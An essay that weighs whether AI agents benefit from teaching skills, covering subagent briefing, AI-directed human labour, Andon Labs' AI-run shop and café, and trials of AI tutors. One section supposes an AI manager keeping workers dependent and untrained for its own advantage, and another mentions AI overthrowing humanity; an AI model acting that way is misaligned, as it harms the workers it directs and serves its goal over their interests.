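Diagnosing what a student knows is simpler when a lead agent teaches a subagent that runs on the same model. The two have the same general knowledge, so the lead can estimate what the subagent knows by considering what it would itself know without the conversation so far. The likely mistake is to forget that the subagent has not seen that conversation. When the student is a weaker or unfamiliar model, it becomes useful to look for a faulty rule, as a tutor does with the child who writes 57 for 81 − 38. The results of Saha and colleagues suggest that this can save a good deal of explaining.

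Clear explanation and choice of detail carry over almost unchanged from teaching people to teaching agents. The evidence for this is mainly developers' experience with vague briefs and bloated instructions, plus the 14-billion-parameter teacher that could write the programs but couldn't help with them. This is enough to cast doubt on the literal claim that teaching skill has no use beyond serving people, because an agent that explains well gets more of its own work done. The evidence does not yet cover teaching adapted to humans, since a good explanation for a subagent doesn't allow for forgetting or discouragement.

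Spacing out reviews has no obvious use here, because a file does not fade and a subagent that exists for an hour has nothing to review. Long jobs do require some rereading. Anthropic's research agent saved its plan outside the conversation so that it could reread it, because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. But the need to reread depended on the amount of text rather than the passage of time, so a forgetting curve would not have helped to schedule it.

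Agents can evidently give up early, whatever the cause, so the skill of motivating a learner may not serve only people. Martin reports that during the Fermat project, the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Anthropic's guide to the same model says that it sometimes stops before finishing a long task and suggests adding an instruction to be persistent. The remedy is a fixed sentence that a timer can send, which takes far less skill than noticing that a particular child has lost heart and finding out why.

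Withholding answers helped Du and colleagues train a model, but it makes little sense for a lead agent, because a subagent retains nothing from working out the answer itself. A lead agent might still hide its own conclusion from a subagent that is checking it, but it would do so to keep the check independent rather than to help the subagent learn.

### Crowded contexts and limited attention

The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is the closest thing agents have to a human limit. Anthropic recommends subagents when a single agent's performance drops measurably because its context has filled up, and Jasper's notes describe early details getting lost in a crowded conversation. For example, an agent may have to read 15 files to find out which service handles refunds. A subagent can read them in a fresh context window and return the answer in one sentence.

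Some advice about human attention also applies to agents. A brief that leaves out irrelevant material and keeps related facts together takes up less of a person's working memory and less of a model's context. This is the closest agents' work comes to having a use for teaching designed for people.

However, the resemblance is loose. A person can hold only a handful of items in mind, while the context window of Anthropic's 2025 research agent held 200,000 tokens, so an explanation broken into steps small enough for a child would be needlessly slow for a subagent. Expertise also reduces the load on a person's working memory, but a page takes up the same number of tokens however well the model knows its contents. And a lead agent can get around a full window by starting another subagent, while a tutor has no equivalent remedy for a tired pupil.

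Training a tutor to write for people with limited attention might also make it better at briefing subagents. But a laboratory that wanted better briefs could get them more directly by training the lead agent on its own subagents. It could run the same task with thousands of different briefs and keep the ones that worked, without waiting for people to learn anything.

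## Agents that must instruct people

An agent without a body can test many briefs on its own subagents, but it needs people for physical work, such as painting a wall or carrying in a crate of milk, and has to tell them what to do. This is the most direct objection to the no-use claim. If an agent's goal depends on people's physical work, the agent benefits from explaining things well to them and from knowing how much they can take in and what they are likely to get wrong.

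Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, encountered this need when it put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The company said that Luna "does not have a physical body" and that general-purpose robots aren't good enough yet, according to the trade news site blooloop. Luna therefore used gig workers to build the shop and hired full-time employees to run it.

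### AI-directed human labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this arrangement to spread through the economy. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and expect a phase of AI-directed human labour to come first. In this phase, AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Workers could carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch each of them and give specific advice in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and could coordinate many people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they work.

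They guess that this phase could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Factor | Increase | Basis for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to manual work |

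The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar give as about 10. They call the note rough and say they are uncertain about these numbers.

Only the first factor comes from directing individual workers, and without it the other two would still give a sixfold increase. Doubling the average worker's output also assumes that advice can bring nearly everyone up to the level of the best. Some of the difference probably comes from strength, dexterity or long practice, which an AI can't pass on through an earpiece. The third factor may depend more on teaching than the first does, since an accountant who moves to a building site has nearly everything to learn.

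This forecast is also relevant to the no-acceleration claim. Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to increase the supply of energy and computing power, which would speed up AI. An AI good at directing the people who build power stations could therefore accelerate AI progress without training any models. They add that faster industrial growth could give a leading country a decisive military advantage and could let AI overthrow humanity sooner. Someone who cares about differential development might not want to speed up work on an ability that makes workers easier to direct.

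In their account, agents would need human manual labor only temporarily. People can work only so efficiently, so demand for more output would drive the development of robots. The robots would take over one task after another, until they were better than the best manual workers at everything. A defender of the no-use claim could say that teaching people will then be useless to agents.

That reply doesn't help much with decisions about what to build first. AI-directed labour requires better thinking but no better machines, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before the robot factories. This stage could also last for some time. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that producing millions of humanoid robots will take years even after someone perfects one.

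Agents may need less human help with physical tasks even before robots improve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a standard that Anthropic previewed in August 2026, which could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. An agent could then start a coffee machine itself, but a person would still have to clean it. Zhu and Cai also judge that robots and automated laboratories have so far worked only within narrow limits and have not been shown to run reliably and unattended in the open world.

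### Instructing and teaching

An agent can instruct a worker without teaching them, just as it can brief a subagent without teaching it. Unlike a subagent, a person keeps a lesson after the conversation ends. An agent that tells a painter which wall to paint blue has instructed the painter. If it shows a new employee how to close the shop, and the employee closes it alone from then on, it has taught the employee.

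Even an agent that only instructs can use some of a teacher's skills. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that an AI handing work to people or to other AI systems needs a good model of what each of them can do. In human organisations, a senior person who overestimates what a junior knows tends to give incomplete instructions. The junior may be reluctant to object, especially when the gap in experience and authority is large. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar errors when an AI gives the instructions.

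Diagnosis is useful to an agent that directs people, because a model of what a worker can do is a learner model. Some knowledge of human limits should help too. Someone on a ladder with a phone to one ear can't keep fifteen instructions in mind, so an agent that gives two at a time should get better work from them. This is closer to human-fitted teaching than anything an agent does for a subagent, because the agent would be fitting its instructions to a person's working memory in order to get its own job done.

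### A shop and a café with AI managers

Two of Andon Labs' businesses show what agents have told people to do. The company gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a three-year lease, $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit. Luna found painters on Yelp and gave them instructions over the phone. This worked, but the painters already knew how to paint, so Luna only had to say what it wanted.

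Managing employees for months went worse. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna also wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. In August 2026, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

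Luna's instructions during a shift could be just as inconsistent. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) draws on Andon Labs' account of an employee who asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee went anyway. When the employee announced another trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

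Luna made some attempt to teach. The Next Web reports that it arranged extra training for the late worker and gave several warnings over a few months. But Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) reports 27 late arrivals by Luna's staff and no formal warnings. The extra training did not stop the lateness, but this is a poor test of Luna's teaching because people who come to work late usually know when they are supposed to arrive.

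Huxiu's other examples suggest that the trouble was weak management more than unclear explanation. Luna and Mona, the agent that manages the café, approved all 26 requests for time off. One approval closed the shop for a day because an employee wanted to attend a friend's graduation and nobody could cover the shift. Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month, although local law forbids working seven days in a row. Andon Labs' researchers had to step in.

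Mona runs on Google's Gemini and manages a café in Stockholm, where baristas make and serve the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it directs them through the messaging app Slack and has written to them outside working hours. A manager that understood its workers better would consider when they are awake to read a message, but this is part of ordinary briefing and doesn't require a theory of learning.

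In the best-documented exchange at the café, the staff taught Mona, the AI manager. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that use fresh ones. One barista told Euronews (2026) about making a "wall of shame" for Mona's unnecessary purchases.

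Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that people carry out without question once they have accepted someone's authority. The instruction about the eggs fell outside the baristas' zone, and following it could have damaged the oven. An agent that knows little about kitchens depends on workers who know enough to object, so it has a reason to see that they are taught well.

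These are anecdotes from a company that benefits from the publicity, as Barmann points out. Andon Labs hasn't compared the agents with a human manager doing the same job, or tested a version of Luna that explains things better. Its accounts show that agents now need people and give them instructions, but no case shows an agent getting more done because it allowed for someone's limited attention or corrected a mistaken belief. The worst failures came from lost records, unenforced rules and ignorance of kitchens, and better teaching would have fixed few of them.

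The agents themselves may also have improved more slowly than the technology. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that agents perform better in simpler operations. A vending machine suits them best, while a shop or café requires them to deal with contractors, baristas and city officials. If dealing with people is part of what makes shops and cafés hard to run, getting better at it would help an agent more there than with a vending machine.

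### Hiring someone for one job

An agent that needs a person only once can look for one who already has the skill. RentAHuman is a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. Semafor reports that the site has more than 11,000 job ads, including ones to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to play exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

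The number of ads doesn't show how many agents need human help, because anyone can post a job that nobody does. The beer delivery is better evidence of real demand, but it is a single case, and it required almost no instruction beyond what to bring and where. People who can already count pigeons or carry beer don't need an agent to teach them how, so even a large market for such jobs would create little use for teaching.

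### When a lesson pays for itself

Teaching is worthwhile when the same person will do the same kind of task many times. Suppose an agent that manages a shop needs an employee to count the stock. Talking the employee through a count takes 10 minutes. A lesson takes 60 minutes, and afterwards the employee needs only 2 minutes of help per count.

| Number of counts | Instructing every time | Teaching first |
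|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 7 | 70 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 8 | 80 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 20 | 200 minutes | 100 minutes |

Teaching pays from the eighth count. In general, it pays when

n × (i − r) > L

where n is the number of tasks, i is the time each one takes to instruct, r is the help a trained worker still needs, and L is the length of the lesson. Here 8n has to be greater than 60, so n has to be greater than 7.5.

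With the same numbers, an agent that could teach the count in 30 minutes would save more time than the lesson took by the fourth count. Forgetting reduces the saving. If the employee remembers the procedure on only 60% of occasions and needs the full 10 minutes on the others, the average saving falls from 8 minutes per count to 4.8, and the hour-long lesson saves more time than it took only by the thirteenth count. If the agent spread the same hour of practice over several days and raised recall to 90%, that would happen by the ninth. Over 20 counts, the agent would save a net 84 minutes instead of 36.

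This example is, in principle, a counterexample to the claim that AI agents have no use of their own for teaching skills. It involves spacing out practice, the skill that seemed most specific to people. Spacing does nothing for a subagent that exists for an hour, but it would help an agent that depends on the same employee for a year. However, the numbers are invented, and an agent has at least two easier ways to get the stock counted.

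One option is to write a checklist. If the checklist takes 20 minutes to prepare and the employee needs 4 minutes to consult it each time, it takes less total time than spoken instruction from the fourth count onward. The lesson takes less total time than the checklist only from the twenty-first count. The next person to do the job can also use the checklist, just as agents can use files written by other agents.

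The other is the live advice that Davidson and Hadshar describe. An AI that watches through a camera can speak while the employee works, so its instructions may take hardly any extra time. If they take 3 minutes per count instead of 10, the lesson saves only 1 minute each time and doesn't save time overall until the sixty-first count. If they take 2 minutes or less, it never does. The technology that would make AI-directed labour most productive would therefore also reduce an agent's reason to teach.

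Whose time is counted also matters. An agent can run many copies of itself, so its time may be cheap, while the employee's time costs wages in either case. But at Mona's café, which makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, running the model often costs as much as the day's revenue or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. That cost covers all of Mona's work, and it is high relative to revenue largely because sales are low. Still, a business that small would benefit from baristas who needed fewer messages.

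The agent's calculation leaves out some of the work it causes for other people. When Mona makes a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part. If baristas and suppliers do the extra work that poor instructions cause, an agent that considers only its own budget has too little reason to instruct well, let alone teach.

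### Workers who leave

When a worker leaves, the agent stops benefiting from having taught them. Suppose the shop counts its stock once a month and each employee has a fixed chance of leaving after each count. If that chance is 10%, an employee does 10 counts on average, so a 60-minute lesson saves the agent 80 minutes. At 20%, the average is 5 counts, and the lesson saves only 40 minutes, 20 fewer than it took. The lesson breaks even at a departure rate of about 13% a month.

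Frequent tasks are much less sensitive to this. If employees open the till every morning, a lesson with the same costs breaks even in eight working days, and nearly anyone worth hiring will stay that long. An agent that ran a shop or factory for years would have good reason to teach the daily tasks and might use checklists for the rare ones.

The agent also has to remember what it has taught each person. Luna lost both its rota and its attendance policy within a few months, and a manager that forgets this much might repeat lessons or rely on an employee it never taught. But trained employees can remember what the agent has lost. Someone who had learned the opening routine could have opened Luna's shop on the second day without waiting for an email, if they knew it was their shift.

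Turnover supports the less-use claim because the agent benefits from teaching an employee only while that person works for it. If an employee leaves after five stock counts, the agent has lost 20 minutes, but the employee can still count stock for the next employer or in a shop of their own. So even where teaching serves an agent's goal, the person taught will often gain more, and for longer.

### Why an agent might prefer dependent workers

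An agent could also benefit from leaving its workers unable to manage alone. A trained employee can ask for higher pay or move to a competitor. A worker who follows step-by-step directions is easier to replace, because the next person can follow the same directions. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI direction could make manual workers more interchangeable and narrow the differences in their wages. They also warn that gaining the extra output could mean losing freedom and other things people value. An agent can keep its workers dependent without deceiving anyone, simply by answering each question and not explaining how to find the answer.

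Software already directs people in ways that do them little good. Tomašev and colleagues describe ride-hailing and delivery systems that assign tasks, set targets and enforce rules. They cite a growing literature that links these systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. The systems resemble the app that Acemoglu and colleagues contrasted with an assistant designed to build cleaners' autonomy. Both the app and the assistant can tell someone what to do next, but only the assistant succeeds if the person eventually needs it less.

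A shop whose employees depend on an AI manager can lose sales when the manager fails. Customers at Luna's shop order by talking to Luna on a telephone. The Next Web reports that in June 2026, two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken. The employee lacked permission rather than skill, but an employee who had never learned how to take a payment would also have lost the sale.

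Whether an agent teaches its workers therefore depends partly on how reliable it is. One that often goes offline or loses its records needs people who can carry on without it. As agents become more reliable, they have less reason to teach, while interchangeable workers remain convenient. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Luna or Mona tried to keep anyone dependent, and both were too generous, if anything. But Petersson told the magazine Inc., as Barmann reports, that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless in following goals. A more ruthless manager might avoid teaching workers unless its owner also rewarded it for what they could do alone.

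## When AI help raises practice scores but not learning

To reward an AI manager for what its workers can do alone, an owner would have to measure that separately from the work they finish. Researchers have measured the two separately in students and programmers. They let some people use AI while practising, then took it away and tested everyone. People who did better while using AI often scored no higher on the test than those who had practised without it, and sometimes scored lower.

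### Practising with GPT-4

The best-known trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of practising mathematics. One group had only a textbook and notes. A second could also use GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third used a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints instead of answers. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and took up four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Everyone then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI:

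| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Open GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 that gives hints | 127% more | About the same |

For example, if students without AI solved 30 of every 100 practice problems, those with open GPT-4 would have solved about 44, and those with the version that gave hints about 68. Judging by practice scores alone, both versions of GPT-4 were better than working without AI, but students who used either version did no better on the exam than students who had worked without it.

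Bastani and colleagues think that students used open GPT-4 as a crutch. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

It is harder to explain why the hints didn't help. Perhaps they guided students through so much of each problem that too little was left to work out. Another suggestion is that students lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers, but students who had given up on it probably wouldn't have solved so many more problems.

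### Whether newer models do less harm

GPT-4, now an old model, sometimes stated false things with confidence, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both models are old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

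*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, using GPT-5 supplied with the correct solution to each problem. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

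| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point difference in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from GPT-5. Exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment instead used a pretest taken without AI, and the difference fell to 6 points, or about 0.19 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among participants).

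Some of the harm may also come from people trying less rather than losing skill. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and people skipped more often after using AI, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make ordinary work feel slow. A tutor would have to address both lost skill and lost effort, but more practice with fractions would not help someone who has stopped trying.

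How people used GPT-5 seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and people who never had AI solved 77%. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so more determined people may have been more likely to ask for hints.

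These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence from students' ordinary work on ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It concludes that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them. The researchers couldn't see whether a student had a chatbot open. But FutureEd reports that the change grew steadily over nearly three years, affected only problems that are easy to hand to an AI, and disappeared when someone supervised the students. Performance on graphing problems did not decline, so a general decline in mathematical skill is an unlikely explanation.

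### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn at work are under more pressure to finish than students are. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior software developers who had used the programming language Python for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct version on request, similar to the open arm of the Turkish trial. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

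The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. This difference of 17 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). It is about a quarter of the other group's score, which makes it larger than the 17% drop in Turkey. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance, partly because several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

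The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. A company that relies on people to check code written by AI especially needs this skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, gives these figures:

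| Way of using the AI | People | Minutes on the task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

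The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average for developers who had no AI. Using AI to understand the work seems to have avoided the harm but added little benefit. The groups are tiny, and developers who ask about concepts may already be more interested in learning.

People who took longer did not always learn more. Those who had the AI fix their errors took the longest and learned the least. People who asked it only about concepts were about as quick as the average AI user, and although they also met many errors, they resolved them on their own.

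Other studies of programming have found similar results. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), by a team at the Technical University of Munich, found that AI improved students' performance on the task but made no significant difference to their understanding of the concepts. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which can do much more of the work than a chat assistant, raise productivity but harm understanding.

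### A tutor that slows pupils down

These studies mostly compare AI with working alone. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a practice program with the same program plus an AI tutor. In March and April 2026, almost 7,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14, in 20 schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a program the researchers had built for the trial.

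All pupils had the same videos, exercises and feedback. Without the AI, a pupil who made a mistake saw a written solution. The AI tutor never gave the final answer, and it helped in three ways:

- Before trying a question, a pupil could ask for help getting started. The tutor offered two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a plausible misconception.
- After a wrong answer, the tutor named the likely misconception and went through the solution one step at a time, checking that the pupil followed.
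- When the written solution was on the screen, the pupil could select any step and get an explanation of the idea behind it.

Oreopoulos and colleagues also varied how pupils moved through the lesson. Under a mastery rule, some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before going on, while others could move on more freely. The researchers expected the AI to work better with the rule, because a pupil who got the tutor to give away an answer would still have to solve the next question.

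Finally, the researchers assigned each pupil at random to one of two topics. A test about a week later had two questions on each topic, so they could compare pupils' scores on the topic they had practised with their scores on the other. Teachers ran the test in class and did not help with the mathematics.

The practice columns below cover the first of the lesson's two exercises, and the test columns cover both.

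| Group | Questions completed | Reached three in a row | Minutes | Later test, practised topic | Later test, other topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, free progress | 5.2 | 30% | 9.0 | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| AI, free progress | 4.2 | 28% | 10.6 | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| No AI, mastery rule | 9.8 | 58% | 15.7 | 37.0% | 32.2% |
| AI, mastery rule | 6.9 | 57% | 16.9 | 39.2% | 33.1% |

#### What the mastery rule did

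The rule nearly doubled the share of pupils who got three answers in a row right but had no clear effect on the test a week later. Among pupils without AI, those under the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average but got only 1.2 more right. Some may have repeated similar questions, or guessed, until they got a streak. Here a streak, which measures practice performance, was a poor sign of what pupils would remember.

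#### What the AI did

With free progress, pupils with AI completed about one question fewer than pupils without it, and under the mastery rule nearly three fewer. They also recovered better from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with AI got the next attempt right after a mistake 40.2% of the time, compared with 31.7% for pupils without it. They needed about 2.2 attempts to get back to a correct answer instead of 3.2, but took about 8 minutes instead of 5.

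This recovery happened while pupils still had the tutor, so it counts as practice performance. Part of it came from the button for getting started, which could help directly with the next question. Among pupils who got the second question wrong and then tried a third, Oreopoulos and colleagues put the AI group's advantage at 9.4 points, or 5.9 points after a cautious correction for the button. The comparison is also imperfect because pupils with AI made fewer mistakes to begin with, and those mistakes may have been of a different kind.

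A week later, pupils under the mastery rule who had used the AI answered the question from the first practised exercise correctly 40.2% of the time, against 37.0% for those who had not. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance in about one in 15 such trials (p = 0.065). The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, as would be expected if the AI had helped pupils learn the practised material. The 3.2-point gain is small, but practice without AI or the mastery rule had added only about 4 points on that exercise.

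On the second exercise, however, the AI group's lead was only about one point. Oreopoulos and colleagues stress the first exercise because the AI and the rule both affected how many pupils reached the second. The AI also looks useful mainly in comparison with the mastery rule alone. As the table shows, pupils with both the AI and the rule did almost as well on the practised topic as pupils with neither, but spent nearly twice as long on the first exercise. On this evidence, a school would have little reason to choose the AI and the rule together over neither.

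The researchers also report a larger gain, of 5.9 points, on the topics they class as more difficult, and no gain on the easier ones. These labels may not mean much, because pupils without AI answered 44% of the later questions on the "more difficult" topics correctly and only 30% on the "easier" ones. The result therefore may not show that a tutor helps most when pupils are stuck.

Software lag early in the week may have hidden some of the benefit, since the AI version needed more exchanges with the program. The trial also lasted only one lesson. The result suggests that a tutor can add something to a good practice program, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

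### Tools for work and tools for learning

Khosravi and colleagues (2026) call the pattern in these trials the learning-performance paradox. As Hardman explains in *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates*, they trace it to developers having built language models for work, where a tool should produce good output with as little effort from the user as possible and can start each conversation afresh. A tool for learning has to leave the thinking to the student and keep track of where the student got stuck in earlier sessions.

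They also object to how researchers measure success. Many reviews that credit AI with better learning count assignments that students completed while they had access to the AI. Even gains measured without the AI may not last. In one experiment they cite, talking to an AI changed people's mistaken beliefs more than reading a textbook correction did, but the advantage had disappeared two months later. The trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues both tested people within minutes, so neither can show how long the differences last.

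As an alternative, Khosravi and colleagues propose AI learning companions, which would combine knowledge of how people learn with a learner model that grows over time, along with safeguards such as transparency and security. Their examples, five existing tools, show what a companion might look like but not whether it teaches better. According to Hardman, only one of the five properly adapts to a lasting picture of each student: RiPPLE, a University of Queensland tool in which students write practice questions and review one another's.

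Another of the five shows how withholding answers can go wrong. The educational charity Khan Academy first designed its tutor, Khanmigo, to respond with questions and never simply give the answer. Staff read the transcripts and found that students were getting frustrated and leaving. Khanmigo now encourages students to try the problem, gives a hint if they get stuck, and works through an example only after they have really tried.

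Letting students decide when they need help can also reduce how much they learn. Knowledge at Wharton describes a later study by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors, who followed members of chess clubs for three months. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64%. Many players in the first group relied on the tutor even though they knew it would hurt their progress. Liu and colleagues doubt that a tutoring mode will solve the problem, because students would still be constantly tempted to use an assistant that gives answers.

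### Withholding, pacing and diagnosis

An agent that only needed a finished task would gain nothing from the three extra minutes that NUMI's pupils spent recovering from a mistake, or from the time a developer spends asking why the code works. This supports the claim that people need a kind of help that agents have little use for, at least when that help means withholding answers and pacing effort.

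The two aims do not always conflict. In Turkey, the version of GPT-4 that held back answers raised practice scores more than the version that gave them. The trials support holding back answers mainly as a way to avoid harm. The Turkish students with hints, the people who asked GPT-5 for hints and the developers who asked for explanations did about as well in the end as people without AI. Only the NUMI trial suggests a gain from AI over otherwise similar practice, and that gain is small.

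The results also don't show that diagnosis serves only people. NUMI's tutor named the pupil's likely misconception, but it also gave hints, step-by-step solutions and questions, and the trial could not separate their effects. Khanmigo's early trouble is another sign that withholding answers well depends on diagnosis. Diagnosis also helped Saha and colleagues' teacher model choose what to explain to its student model.

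A follow-up trial could separate these skills. One group of pupils would use NUMI's tutor as it is. Another would get the same hints and pauses, but with explanations written for a common mistake instead of the pupil's own. If both groups did equally well a week later, the benefit would come from pacing and restraint, the parts of teaching that agents have least reason to use. If the first group did better, improving the tutor would mean making it better at diagnosing mistakes, and some of that improvement could also help agents.

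## How much AI tutors raise learning and what limits them

The AI tutor in NUMI raised later test scores only slightly, if at all, but reported gains in some other trials are much larger. The reason for the difference matters to the claim that teaching serves only people. If a better tutor needs a stronger model, that model will also make a better agent. If tutors are limited by product design or pupils' effort, developers could improve them without any new model capability.

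Five trials used AI tutors in different ways. At Harvard, the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller had students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in class. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the students gained about twice as much from the tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) tested a model in Britain that chatted with pupils who had just got a question wrong on Eedi's mathematics platform. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone by the same Google team and the education organisation Fab AI. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) used AI to help choose exercises for pupils learning Python in Taipei. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026)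 followed pupils in Tennessee who practised with Khanmigo for up to two years.

| Trial | Pupils | Comparison | Length | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 194 | Their usual class | One lesson each way | Straight after the lesson | Average score 4.4 against 3.6 |
| Britain | 165 | Human tutors, or written hints | May to June 2025 | First question on the next topic | 66.2% correct, against 60.7% with human tutors and 56.2% with hints |
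| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | Usual lessons | 9 weeks | Outside test at the end | 0.258 SD higher |
| Taipei | 770 | Same course and chatbot, exercises in a fixed order | 5 months | Written exam at the end | 0.15 SD higher |
| Tennessee | About 2,500 | Usual remedial sessions | 2 years | District's mathematics test | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |

### Separating the AI from the rest of the lesson

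In Sierra Leone, Gemini was one part of a new kind of lesson, used in two of the four mathematics periods each week. Teachers explained the aims, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. One pupil in each pair typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. Teachers of the comparison classes had the same training but continued their usual lessons. The gain therefore includes the effects of the tablets, the pair work and the lesson plans as well as Gemini.

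The researchers acknowledge this and say the teachers' contribution was no less essential than Gemini's. To find out what Gemini added, they would have needed a third set of classes that did the same pair work with, say, worked examples on a tablet. The size of the gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488 SD. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

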